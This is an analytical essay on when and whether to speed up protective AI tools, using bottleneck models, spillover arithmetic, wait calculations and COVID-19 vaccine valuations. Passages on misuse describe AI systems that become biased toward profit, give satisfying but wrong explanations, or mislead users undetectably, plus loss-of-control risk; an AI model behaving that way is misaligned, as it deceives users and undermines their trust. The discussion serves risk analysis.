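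Suppose a treaty-verification tool needs four months of programming, then three months of trials, then nine months for two governments to approve it. Done one after another, these steps take 16 months. AI that programs ten times as fast would save 3.6 months. If the governments can instead start their review on the first day, using a plan of the tool, the project takes nine months, which saves seven, and faster programming saves nothing more. In practice the governments would probably want to see some trial results before approving the tool, so the saving would be smaller.

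Jones has a more general model of such bottlenecks in research. In his main example, machines of all kinds account for a third of the spending, and making them infinitely productive would make research 2.25 times as fast. The gain is limited because the other tasks account for two thirds of the spending and, in this example, two thirds of the delay. Removing the machines' third of the delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. The money saved pays for 1.5 times as much of the remaining work, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and the rest still needed microscopes and other equipment, research would speed up by just 44%.

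Taking over people's tasks matters more. Research would go 4 times as fast if infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of what researchers do now, and 225 times as fast if they did 90% of it. So the last few tasks left to people can hold back nearly everything else. Jones's example is AlphaFold, which hasn't by itself sped up drug design very much.

Bottlenecks are more severe in some fields than in others. Jones bases his example on a study that compared research teams made up of different people, and machines might behave differently. He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking. Bun's 11 days fit that. But Jones's model assumes people can spend the money they save on more of the slow work, whereas a government may take nine months to approve a tool however much the team is willing to spend.

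### Does AI have to learn on the job?

Trials with real users may be another slow step, and researchers disagree about how much of it AI can skip. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 discussion with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers then have to wait for that experience to accumulate, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still makes serious mistakes.

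Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that AI might learn most of what it needs from games, programming and simulations. After ten million such practice runs, it might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of another ten million. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. He would be most convinced if developers built a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in a laboratory. A general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights by 2026 would also have changed his view a lot.

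AI has since improved enormously at programming, but it could always practise programming easily, so this progress doesn't settle the question. The models that fell short on Epoch's office tasks may have lacked experience on the job, or they may not have been capable enough yet.

A team can allow for both possibilities by starting a small trial with a few real users now. If Narayanan is right, the trial collects experience that later AI can't replace. If Cotra is right, later AI may not need most of that experience, but the users will have learned when to trust the tool and their organisation will have finished its legal checks. The trial should be somewhere mistakes do little harm. A team building a negotiation tool, for example, could try it on office leases first and leave arms control until later.

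### Postponing the work but preparing for it

In *The Launch Sequence*, the Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to apply this kind of timing to a whole set of projects. It began in August 2025 with 16 proposals for work that companies are unlikely to do soon enough. By the following January, IFP reported that one had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation, and that a new fund would buy technical documents from biotechnology companies, as another had proposed. *The Great Refactor* had grants to explore founding a nonprofit. This is quick for institutions, but after five months the nonprofit was still at the exploratory stage, whereas Bun's whole translation took less than two weeks.

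IFP would postpone formally verifying the software in all critical infrastructure, which means proving mathematically that each program always does what its specification requires. Formal verification can prevent whole classes of attack, but it has been very laborious. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. In 2025 IFP thought that verifying all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better AI might suddenly make it affordable. Until then, it recommended measuring AI's progress and preparing the policies and relationships needed to use verification quickly. It argued that people can start addressing slow government purchasing now.

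Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, and Syme's 1,200 proofs followed four months later. But AI also writes far more code that needs checking. In a programme for the British research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) argues that the ability to verify software hasn't kept pace. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, verified systems are still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another.

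Cheap proofs would remove only some of the obstacles to verifying software. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why so little software is verified: the tools are missing, using them is costly, and people may not adopt the verified code. A proof needs an exact mathematical definition of what each instruction does, which old languages such as COBOL may lack. Work on these definitions could start before proofs are affordable. In its January call, IFP also asks for benchmarks and practice environments for verification, which would help developers train better models and help everyone else see when to act.

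An example in money shows how a wait calculation works. Suppose it would cost $10 million today to verify a water company's control software, the price halves every six months, and flaws in the software cause an expected $100,000 of damage a month. At first, waiting a month saves about $1.1 million, far more than the damage. The saving shrinks as the price falls, so the best time to verify the software is after 21 months, when the price is about $870,000 and the monthly saving equals the damage.

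But if the company needs 18 months to approve and buy verified software, it has to begin in month 3 to have the software in month 21. If it begins in month 21, it will have the software in month 39. The extra 18 months of damage cost $1.8 million, and the lower price makes up for only about $760,000 of that.

The damage may also grow if attackers get better AI. If the expected damage rises to $500,000 a month, the best date for verification moves from month 21 to month 7. Purchasing takes 18 months, so the company would then be late even if it began today.

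## Can speeding up a beneficial tool do harm?

Speeding up a beneficial tool can do harm, though for most tools the harm is probably smaller than the benefit. Work on the tool may bring dangerous AI closer, and people may misuse the tool or become careless because of it. Tools that speed up AI research or help people make secret deals or binding threats need the most caution.

### When the danger also comes sooner

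*Spillover* is the effect that work on one tool has on the pace of AI in general. Suppose a team brings a protective tool forward by three months, but its methods help AI companies build a dangerous system half a month sooner. The tool then gains only 2.5 months on the danger. In a close race with the same uncertainty as in the DNA-screening example, the chance that the speedup determines which comes first falls from 9.9% to 8.3%.

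Everyone else who is preparing for the danger also loses half a month, including the legislators writing rules and the hospitals replacing old computers. Let s be the speedup in months and e the number of months by which the danger comes sooner. Let b be the benefit of each month the tool gains on the danger, and c the cost of each month that all the other preparations lose. The work breaks even when

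(s − e) × b = e × c.

With a three-month speedup and half a month of spillover, the team does more good than harm unless a month of all the other preparations is worth more than five months of this one tool. If a month of those preparations is worth ten months of the tool, the spillover must stay below 3/11 of a month, or about eight days, for the team to do more good than harm.

Work on adoption usually has very little spillover. When a ministry finishes its legal checks early, it gets the tool sooner, but no AI company learns how to build a better model.

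### Which tools speed up AI in general?

Forethought regards some tools, such as negotiation aids, as peripheral to AI progress. They may speed it up by adding to the excitement about AI and so attracting investment, but may also slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, which seems right for a small project. If 20 of 10,000 researchers left general AI work for a year to build negotiation tools, and progress fell in proportion, AI would be less than a day behind at the end of the year.

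Automating research is riskier, because methods that automate one field, such as safety research, may help to automate another. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having such a tool early against how much better prepared the world would be if nobody hurried it and AI in general came later. The answer may change over time, because going without a useful tool becomes a greater loss as AI tools do more of the important work.

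Spillover also depends on what a team publishes. A better screen layout for mediators would be little use to an AI company. But if the team publishes 100,000 practice negotiations with reliable scores, companies can train general models on them, which may make the models better at planning and persuasion as well as at finding fair deals.

### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

People whose work speeds up AI often say that others would soon have done the same work. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post from 2023, argues against this excuse. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written that the technique mattered little to AI progress at the time, and that others were increasingly certain to develop it.

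The post objects that few people worked at the cutting edge of AI and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so even an obvious idea might have gone unused for a long time. It adds that small early advances compound, and would quickly add up if every safety researcher used the same excuse.

Commenters objected strongly to the argument about compounding. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months, and a discovery raises it by 5% at once. General progress would have produced the same gain in about 13 days, so every later level of capability arrives about 13 days sooner. The lead stays at about 13 days even as the extra capability grows.

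One of the post's writers answered with an example in which a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money puts total investment 1.3 months ahead of schedule in both the first year and the tenth.

A lasting increase in the pace of research is worse than a single jump. If a research agent makes AI progress 1% faster from now on, a danger 30 months away comes about nine days sooner, and one 60 months away about 18 days sooner. This is another reason to be more careful with research agents than with most tools.

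The argument that someone else would soon have made the same discovery applies to its benefits as well as its harms. If someone else would have made it a month later, the discovery brings forward both dangerous AI and any tool that needed it by at most about a month. A team can claim to have sped up its tool by three months while barely speeding up dangerous AI only if rivals were working on the discovery and not on the tool. That may well be true of treaty verification, since many companies want better training methods but hardly any want tools for inspecting missile sites.

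### Can faster progress now buy time later?

Christiano also argued that leaving AI abilities undiscovered is harmful, because people then underestimate what AI can do and progress is more abrupt when they find out. The post replies that nobody can correct this underestimate without discovering new abilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. According to the post, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew about the method for years before AI companies began training their models to reason this way. A commenter doubted that this had delayed anything, because researchers would naturally try the method once models were good enough to benefit.

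Another comment gives a break-even calculation. Suppose AI becomes a year more advanced today, but dangerous AI arrives only half a year sooner, because chip production and staff training can't speed up as much. People lose a year now and get half a year back later, when progress is slower than it would have been. They break even if a year close to the danger is twice as useful as a year now (0.5 × 2 = 1), and come out ahead if it is three times as useful.

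Time close to the danger could be more useful because researchers can study more realistic systems and governments pay more attention. Even so, the commenter thought that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3, although less harmful than it looked. The case for faster progress is probably weaker in late 2026. AI agents already do useful safety experiments, so the time lost now may be almost as valuable as the time gained later. The later gain in time is also uncertain. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts looked at past technologies and found, in very preliminary work, that a large advance didn't seem to change the rate of progress afterwards.

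Some people don't consider an earlier arrival of advanced AI harmful. One commenter asked what someone should do if they think war, bioweapons and other dangers are more likely to cause a catastrophe in a world without advanced AI than AI is to cause one. That person could see spillover as a benefit.

### How large is the spillover from safety work?

A third comment estimates the spillover from AI safety research as a whole by multiplying three numbers.

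- A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of AI researchers, which the commenter puts at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on them directly. The guess is 10%.
- C is the harm of advancing capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of advancing safety research by a month. The guess is 10.

The product, 1% to 10%, is the harm as a share of the benefit. At the upper end, an extra month of work by the whole safety field brings capabilities forward by 1% of a month, or about seven hours. Each of those hours does ten times as much harm as an hour of safety research does good, so the harm cancels a tenth of the benefit. The commenter's own estimate was closer to 1%, because capabilities also depend on things other than research, such as better chips. The calculation already accounts for small accelerations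 adding up, since A covers every safety researcher.

The size of the harm relative to the benefit depends almost entirely on B. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as capabilities researchers do, B is 100% and the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit. The commenter thought many people in AI safety believed something like this, and that some put B at 1,000% for the best alignment work, which would make the harm at least as large as the benefit. B may also have risen since 2023, because safety teams now build and improve agents that can do both safety and capabilities research.

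Avoiding every topic with some spillover would also do harm. The commenter guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, because the remaining topics would become crowded.

In the discussion, the post's writers said they worried less about such side effects than about people who deliberately advance AI and justify it as good for safety. Their argument therefore has little force against a negotiation tool, but much more against a company that builds a stronger general model because safety researchers might learn from it.

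### Secret deals and credible threats

A tool can also do harm by working as its makers intended. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. An officer who wants to join a coup now has to risk telling someone. A confidential matching service could question 100 officers and introduce the willing ones to one another only if there were at least 40. The same service could help 40 employees report a crime by their employer. Companies could also use a confidential negotiator to fix prices.

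Forethought is also worried about tools that let people make binding commitments. Suppose a government demands a concession worth $1 billion and threatens sanctions that would cost its rival $5 billion and itself $2 billion. The rival may refuse because it doubts the government would hurt itself to carry out the threat. But if an AI system will automatically impose the sanctions after a refusal and nobody can stop it, the rival does better to give in. Each side then has a reason to set up such a system before the other does. If both do so and their demands are incompatible, the systems will carry out both threats.

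Speeding up a beneficial tool also speeds up its misuse. Suppose a coordination tool would arrive in six months, and a law against automated price-fixing will take effect in nine. If the tool arrives three months sooner, companies could use it to fix prices for six months before the law applies, instead of three. General models would soon have made misuse possible anyway, but harm done in the extra months can be lasting. If the tool helped a coup succeed, for example, the effects could last for decades.

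The best reply is that people will build these tools whatever a careful team does, because businesses want faster negotiation and cheaper ways to settle disputes. A careful team that starts early can build a safer version and perhaps make it the standard. The team could begin with a facilitator that shows everyone in a group the same summary, since such a tool would be of little use to plotters. A program that looks for loopholes in an organisation's rules should be open to all the organisation's members, so they can close loopholes before someone exploits them. An AI treaty inspector could be limited to answering questions both governments had agreed on, and could then delete their data.

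Confidentiality is harder to make safe. Two governments may reveal what they would really accept only if nobody else can see it, but a cartel would want the same protection. The makers could check their customers' identities and let a court open the records, but some governments would then refuse to use the tool. A careful team also cannot stop others from copying its published methods without the safeguards.

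### Tools that mislead the people who trust them

Tools for reasoning can also be used to manipulate people. In a 2026 essay, Forethought describes AI systems that write propaganda for each reader, cast doubt on reliable institutions or bury important facts under many readable but distracting reports. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company might train an assistant partly on the profit it brings in and never notice that its advice has become biased.

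Such damage may reinforce itself through the feedback loop that Finnveden described for people with poor judgement. AI systems also learn from text that earlier systems wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. People have usually adapted to new kinds of deception, and Forethought mentions other limits on the damage, such as contact with people who hold different beliefs. But AI may change what people read much faster than they can adapt.

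Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes two main risks when AI does most of the work of building these tools. A tool may mislead its users in ways nobody can detect, or people may come to trust a poor tool so much that better ones can't replace it. If a mediocre fact-checker comes out three months early and becomes the one everyone uses, the speedup has done harm. Forethought replies that some tool will come first in any case, and that it may be worse if the people who worry about these risks hold back and let others build the first one.

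The problem is more serious where the answers are hard to check. An AI that explains ethical concepts might learn to give explanations that people find satisfying, whether or not they are right. Speeding up misinformation trackers could do harm for another reason. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement, and Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of it. If AI supplies that judgement, anyone with enough computing power can build one, including a government that wants to label its critics as liars.

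Forethought recommends that makers let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves. It would also prefer the builders to be organisations whose incentives match the public good. Such organisations may not be able to afford the computing power to build tools, so it suggests that they test other people's tools and publish the results, which could cost much less. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because a good test puts pressure on the companies whose tools nearly everyone already uses.

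### Does protection make people careless?

People sometimes take more risks when they are protected. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example that countries with better bunkers might want to start more wars. The paper also discusses whether engineers could make defences that work only when a country is really defending itself. That would be hard to do with software.

Suppose a safety tool cuts the chance of a disaster from each AI release by 40%. If the company then releases 1.67 times as many equally risky models, the expected number of disasters is about the same as before, because 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1. If the increase in releases is smaller, the tool still helps. The company may also release models it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the total risk a company may take, so that the company can't simply use a better tool to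 justify more releases.

Governments could be careless in a similar way if they relied on defensive technology and put off controls on AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls such reliance reckless and doubts that defences can work against every weapon of mass destruction. Its main example is biological weapons, which it expects to be much easier to make than to defend against. Threats of retaliation also can't deter a suicidal terrorist, so defenders would have to block each attack. And defences against human attackers would not be enough if AI systems turned out to be hard to align. The paper accepts that strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials would improve the plan, but these would need much more government involvement.

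These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone. They are weaker reasons against building any particular defence, as long as governments don't treat it as a reason to do nothing else.

### Speeding up protection or slowing down danger?

Forethought prefers speeding up protective tools to slowing down risky applications, for two related reasons. First, it meets less resistance. Many people are working hard to advance technology, and delays often have real downsides, so trying to slow it down creates opponents. But almost everyone can support a better fact-checker. Second, it is easier, because one group can speed up a tool alone, whereas if one company gives up a profitable technology, another may take its place. Forethought still wants some people to work on slowing down risky applications, though it thinks this is less promising and less neglected.

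*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* points out that acting alone is also dangerous. Suppose ten groups each consider building a tool that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one builds it is about 65%. Groups that ask one another first would avoid some of these mistakes.

The two approaches also affect the timing differently. The table compares a three-month change in each case. The last column applies to preparations that don't depend on better AI.

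| Action | Tool's gain on the danger | Time for other preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the tool, with no spillover | 3 months | No change |
| Speed up the tool, with half a month of spillover | 2.5 months | Half a month less |
| Delay only the danger | 3 months | 3 months more |
| Pause all leading AI work while the tool needs a better model | None | 3 months more |
| Pause all leading AI work while the tool needs only official approval | 3 months | 3 months more |

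The best argument for restraint is that a delay helps many preparations at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide and eventually use them. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under such a halt and high if governments keep intervening as little as they do now. These ratings are the paper's own judgements, and it acknowledges that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and might have to last for decades.

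AI companies have begun to discuss milder limits. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures for such limits, but warned of the drawbacks of the measure OpenAI prefers, which is how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models would keep improving about half as fast under a cap on that measure. If this also holds for closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a year under the cap would delay general progress by about six months at most.

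Some tools serve both approaches. Governments may accept a limit on AI only if they can check that their rivals are keeping to it, so speeding up the development of tools that verify treaties may also make such a limit possible sooner.

For other tools, a funder has to choose between speeding up the tool and delaying a danger. Suppose there are ten equally important preparations for the danger, and a grant can either speed up one of them by three months or pay for a campaign to delay the danger by a year. A successful campaign gives the ten preparations a total of 120 extra months, so the campaign is the better choice if it raises the chance of the delay by more than 2.5 percentage points. If half of the preparations need better AI first and gain nothing from the delay, the campaign has to raise the chance by more than five points. A small group with a policy paper will rarely manage that,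 but a large AI company or a government that changed its position might.

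## How can the value of a speedup be estimated?

If a danger continues month after month, the value of a speedup is the number of months gained times the harm the tool prevents per month. If the danger comes only once, the value is the chance that the speedup makes the tool arrive before the danger, times the harm the tool would then prevent. Both estimates depend on when the tool would have arrived without the extra work, which nobody can observe once the team has done that work.

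### When would the tool have arrived anyway?

One way to estimate when a tool would have come into use without a speedup is to look at similar tools that nobody hurried. If ten such tools came into use an average of seven months after general models became good enough for the task, and the hurried tool took four months, the speedup appears to be three months.

Comparing a project with the usual development time can be badly misleading, as COVID-19 vaccines show. By IFP's figures, Operation Warp Speed took nine months, less than a tenth of the usual time, which implies a speedup of at least 81 months. But developers outside Warp Speed also hurried during the pandemic. By February 2021, countries were also vaccinating large numbers of people with Russia's Sputnik V and China's Sinovac (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021, *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine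 supply*). The right comparison is with how long vaccines would have taken in the pandemic without Warp Speed, which can't be observed.

Funders also tend to choose tools that look promising, which might have arrived early even without funding. Choosing by lot among equally good applications would remove this bias, but it requires many tools. If arrival dates have a standard deviation of six months, and a funder supports ten tools out of 20, the difference between the two groups' average arrival dates has a standard error of about 2.7 months. A three-month speedup would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the error to one month would take about 70 tools in each group.

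Another way is to ask forecasters, before the work begins, when the tool would arrive if the project were funded and when it would arrive if it weren't. The difference is the estimated speedup. This stops a team from deciding afterwards how slow everyone else would have been. However, only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked, and forecasters may make the same mistake in both. *Vaccines at Velocity* (Więcek, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) mentions an early simulation of COVID-19 vaccine trials that overestimated how long they would take. Anyone who judged a vaccine programme against that simulation would have overestimated the time it saved by months.

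The same error is likely with AI, since people have often underestimated general progress. A funder can partly correct for it by asking the same forecasters when 30 tools that it won't support will arrive. If those tools arrive an average of two months sooner than forecast, the funder should move the "no money" date for its own tool two months earlier.

### How often do two people invent the same thing?

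A third estimate comes from the history of invention. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s without knowing of the other's work. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to a passage by Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Brooke explains that Merton thought even discoveries with one discoverer would usually have been made by others if nobody had beaten them to it. If that were true of AI tools, speeding one up would rarely gain much.

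A list of ideas that several people had independently doesn't show how common such coincidences are, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both kinds.

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Scientists' projects, from a 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
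| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| US patent applications, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

Clancy inferred the survey figure from the answers of 1,947 academics. Of these, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project is about twice 1.2%. The 5.6% figure is probably too high, because one author may have introduced the same term in two papers.

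If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else does within 20 years is 54% to 67%. Clancy estimates that other people reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions over the following decade. The components of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, for example, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to (Roughly) Daily.

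Wars are a rough test, because they stop rivals from reading each other's work. During the First World War, scientists' citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics became less similar. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

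These rates would make the value of almost any speedup enormous, but they are surely too low for AI tools. They are averages over mostly obscure ideas, and Clancy finds that independent discovery is more common when people know in advance that an idea will be big. They also count only cases where someone else comes up with the same idea, but a rival can replace a tool without reinventing it. A ministry that needs forecasts doesn't care whether its supplier uses Mantic's method or Preseen's.

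The time rivals take to follow a success is better evidence, but it is also biased. The makers of RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 within about seven months, but they knew that DeepMind had solved the problem and would probably have taken longer otherwise. Rivals who finish at almost the same time provide better evidence still. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in cyber skills in the same month as Claude Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. If Anthropic had never built its model, one with similar skills would still have existed within weeks.

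With AI tools, background growth also limits the wait. Let M be the number of months until general models match the tool, and let λ be the monthly rate at which some rival would finish an equivalent. If λ is constant, the expected speedup is

(1 − e^(−λM))/λ months.

If M is eight months and λ is about 2.5% a year, the rate in the scientific studies, rivals hardly matter and the expected speedup is 7.9 months. At 10% a month, the expected speedup is 5.5 months, and at 50% a month, which might describe a crowded and profitable field, it is two months. A funder can roughly estimate λ by counting the teams already at work and asking how far along they are.

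The three methods will often give different estimates. If they give one, three and nine months, the honest input is a range of one to nine months, because a funder who picks the most convenient estimate can make almost any project look good.

### Two models with invented numbers

Suppose that there is a 0.2% chance each month of some disaster, that a tool prevents 30% of such disasters, and that extra work brings the tool forward by three months. The value of the speedup is

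monthly risk × share prevented × months gained = 0.2% × 30% × 3,

or 0.18 percentage points off the chance of a disaster.

Now suppose that the danger comes once, at an uncertain date, with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The tool would prevent half of that harm if it came first and none if it came second. In a close race with the uncertainty used earlier for DNA screening, a three-month speedup reverses the order with probability 9.9%. The value is

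chance of order reversal × chance of harm × share prevented = 9.9% × 5% × 50%,

or 0.25 points.

| Type of danger | Three months gained | One month gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 0.18 points | 0.06 points |
| Comes once | 0.25 points | 0.08 points |

If the tool would have arrived two months sooner without the team than the team believed, the speedup is worth two thirds less in both models. A common mistake is to credit the team with everything the tool does. If the tool stays in use for five years, it prevents 3.6 points of risk by the first formula (0.2% × 30% × 60), but the speedup accounts for only the first 0.18.

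*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes state risks from step risks, using Nick Bostrom's terms. A *state risk*, such as the risk of nuclear war, adds up over the years that people remain in a vulnerable condition. A *step risk* comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and ends once people are safely through it.

A team's aim should depend on whether it is addressing a state risk or a step risk. Against a state risk, every month of earlier use helps by about the same amount, and even a late tool helps once it arrives. Against a step risk, a tool that arrives a week late may be useless, but one that arrives a week early may be as good as one that arrives a year early, provided people have had time to adopt it.

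Some tools reduce a step risk gradually. McAleese guessed in 2022 that each year of research on AI alignment would lower the risk from the first superintelligence by about one percentage point. On that guess, a research tool that adds three months' worth of research before the transition would lower the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the estimate doesn't depend on whether the speedup changes which comes first. This approach probably suits automated safety research better than the order-reversal model does.

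McAleese used the guess to ask whether superintelligence should come sooner or later. By that guess, a year's delay lowers the step risk by one percentage point, but it also adds a year of exposure to the state risks that a safe superintelligence could remove. Natural state risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, too little to justify hurrying. Hurrying would be safer if all the other state risks together added more than one percentage point a year.

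### Spillover, cost and ranges

Spillover reduces this estimate. If the team's work also brings the single danger forward by half a month, the chance of reversing the order falls from 9.9% to 8.3%, as calculated in the previous section, and the value falls from 0.25 to 0.21 points. Everyone else also has half a month less to prepare. If a month of their preparation is worth 0.1 points, this subtracts another 0.05 and leaves 0.16.

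Suppose the work costs $2 million. It then reduces the risk by 0.08 percentage points per million dollars, which a funder can compare with other projects. To compare it with projects unrelated to disasters, the funder must value the harm in dollars. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.16 percentage points is worth $160 million, or 80 times the cost of the work. The cost should also include the value of what the team would otherwise have done, which may be more than its salaries.

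An answer such as 0.18 points looks more precise than it is, so it is better to calculate with a range for each input. The calculation for the continuing danger assumes the following 90% ranges.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly risk | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Share prevented | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Months gained | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Multiplying the three low values gives 0.0075 points, and multiplying the high ones gives 4.3. That range is far too wide, because independent inputs are rarely all low or all high at once. The high values are four, two and three times the middle ones, and the low values are smaller by the same factors. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these factors combine to

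e^√(ln(4)² + ln(2)² + ln(3)²) = 6.7.

The 90% range for the result therefore runs from 0.18/6.7 to 0.18 × 6.7, or from about 0.03 to 1.2 points.

The mean result is 0.35 points, about twice the median, because a few very high results raise it. If the ranges are right, multiplying single best guesses will therefore tend to undervalue the work. But the difference comes entirely from unlikely cases, and the curves leave out the possibility that the work gains nothing. If there is a 40% chance that it gains nothing because a rival would have launched the same tool in the same week, the mean falls to 0.21 points.

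A spreadsheet can do all this by drawing 10,000 random values for each input and multiplying them. It can also handle inputs that depend on each other. For example, faster general progress might both raise the monthly risk and shorten the speedup, which would narrow the range.

### What was faster vaccination worth?

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo et al., 2021) in effect applies the model for a continuing harm to COVID-19 vaccines. It puts the pandemic's worldwide harm at $1 trillion a month, multiplies this by the share that vaccination has relieved by each date, and adds up the result over two years. In this calculation, vaccinating the first quarter of a country's people relieves 40% to 60% of the country's harm, because the most vulnerable go first, and vaccinating 70% relieves all of it.

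By this method, factories able to make three billion courses of vaccine a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) were worth $17.4 trillion, or over $5,800 a course. Buyers were paying $6 to $40. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) concludes that drug companies are unlikely to have enough private incentive to build as much capacity, or to build it as quickly, as would be best for society.

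For speedups, the more useful figures are those for adding another billion courses a year from April 2021.

| Capacity already in place | Value of the addition | World reaches 70% sooner by | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion courses | $1,940 billion | 10.2 months | $190 billion |
| 3 billion | $989 billion | 5.0 months | $198 billion |
| 4 billion | $540 billion | 2.9 months | $186 billion |

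Each month of speedup is worth a little under $200 billion, even though the pandemic causes $1 trillion of harm a month. By the time nearly 70% of the world is vaccinated, vaccination has already relieved most of the harm. Rich countries have finished vaccinating by then, so the last months of the speedup mostly benefit poorer countries, whose smaller economies count for less in this model. Multiplying five months by $1 trillion would overstate the value about fivefold.

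The date of a milestone can also understate the value of a speedup. Having capacity for all three billion courses in January, rather than half of it in April, brings the 70% mark forward by only 1.5 months but is worth $1.3 trillion, because many more people get early doses. The date of one milestone is therefore a poor measure of a speedup. For an AI tool, the calculation should include how many people use it each month and what they gain from it.

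The results depend on the assumptions. If every vaccination in a country relieves the same amount of harm, the extra billion courses are worth $1,412 billion instead of $989 billion. Other estimates of the total harm ran from $2.6 trillion to $3.5 trillion a month. Prices were so low that more capacity was a bargain under any of these assumptions.

Castillo and colleagues also compared a vaccine with 70% efficacy available immediately to one with 95% efficacy available two months later, and found them equally valuable. A team with a mediocre but safe tool could make the same comparison before spending two more months improving it.

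None of these values shows how much of the speedup any one policy caused. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists behind the paper, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that if governments' advance orders raised capacity from two to three billion courses, they were worth $2.4 trillion. That figure comes from simple subtraction, but it depends on what capacity would have been without the orders, which, like the date without the speedup, was not observed.

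Published figures for Operation Warp Speed also differ in whether they measure the value of having vaccines and treatments or the value of getting them sooner. According to RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed* (2025), vaccines and treatments added about $930 billion to US economic activity in their first year and prevented deaths valued at another $371 billion. Having them was therefore worth about $108 billion a month, but the programme's contribution is only the value of the months by which it brought them forward. According to the White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20*, government economists estimated in the summer of 2020 that each month of speedup was worth $155 billion.

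The programme spent about $15 billion, according to Tabarrok's testimony to Congress, *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021* (Mercatus Center). At $155 billion a month, it paid for itself if it brought vaccination forward by three days. The government had an interest in a high figure, but even if the true value was a tenth of that, a month would have been enough. This break-even calculation is useful because nobody knows when vaccines would have arrived without Warp Speed. Almost any plausible gain, whether two months or 20, is above the break-even point.

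Więcek and colleagues measured the value of a speedup in lives rather than dollars, by simulating how many deaths would have been prevented by July 2021 if vaccination had started 30, 60 or 90 days earlier. In the United Kingdom, 30 days would have prevented about 10,000 deaths and 90 days about 48,000, nearly five times as many. Infections were already rising fast that winter, so a 30-day speedup would have protected few people before the peak. In the United States, 30 days would have prevented 53,000 deaths and 90 days 130,000, about two and a half times as many. The increase was proportionally smaller there partly because makers couldn't have supplied enough doses 90 days earlier.

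The estimate also depends on when the count ends. If it runs to January 2022, the American figure for 90 days falls from 130,000 to 65,000, because people vaccinated earlier also lose protection earlier and some die in the next wave.

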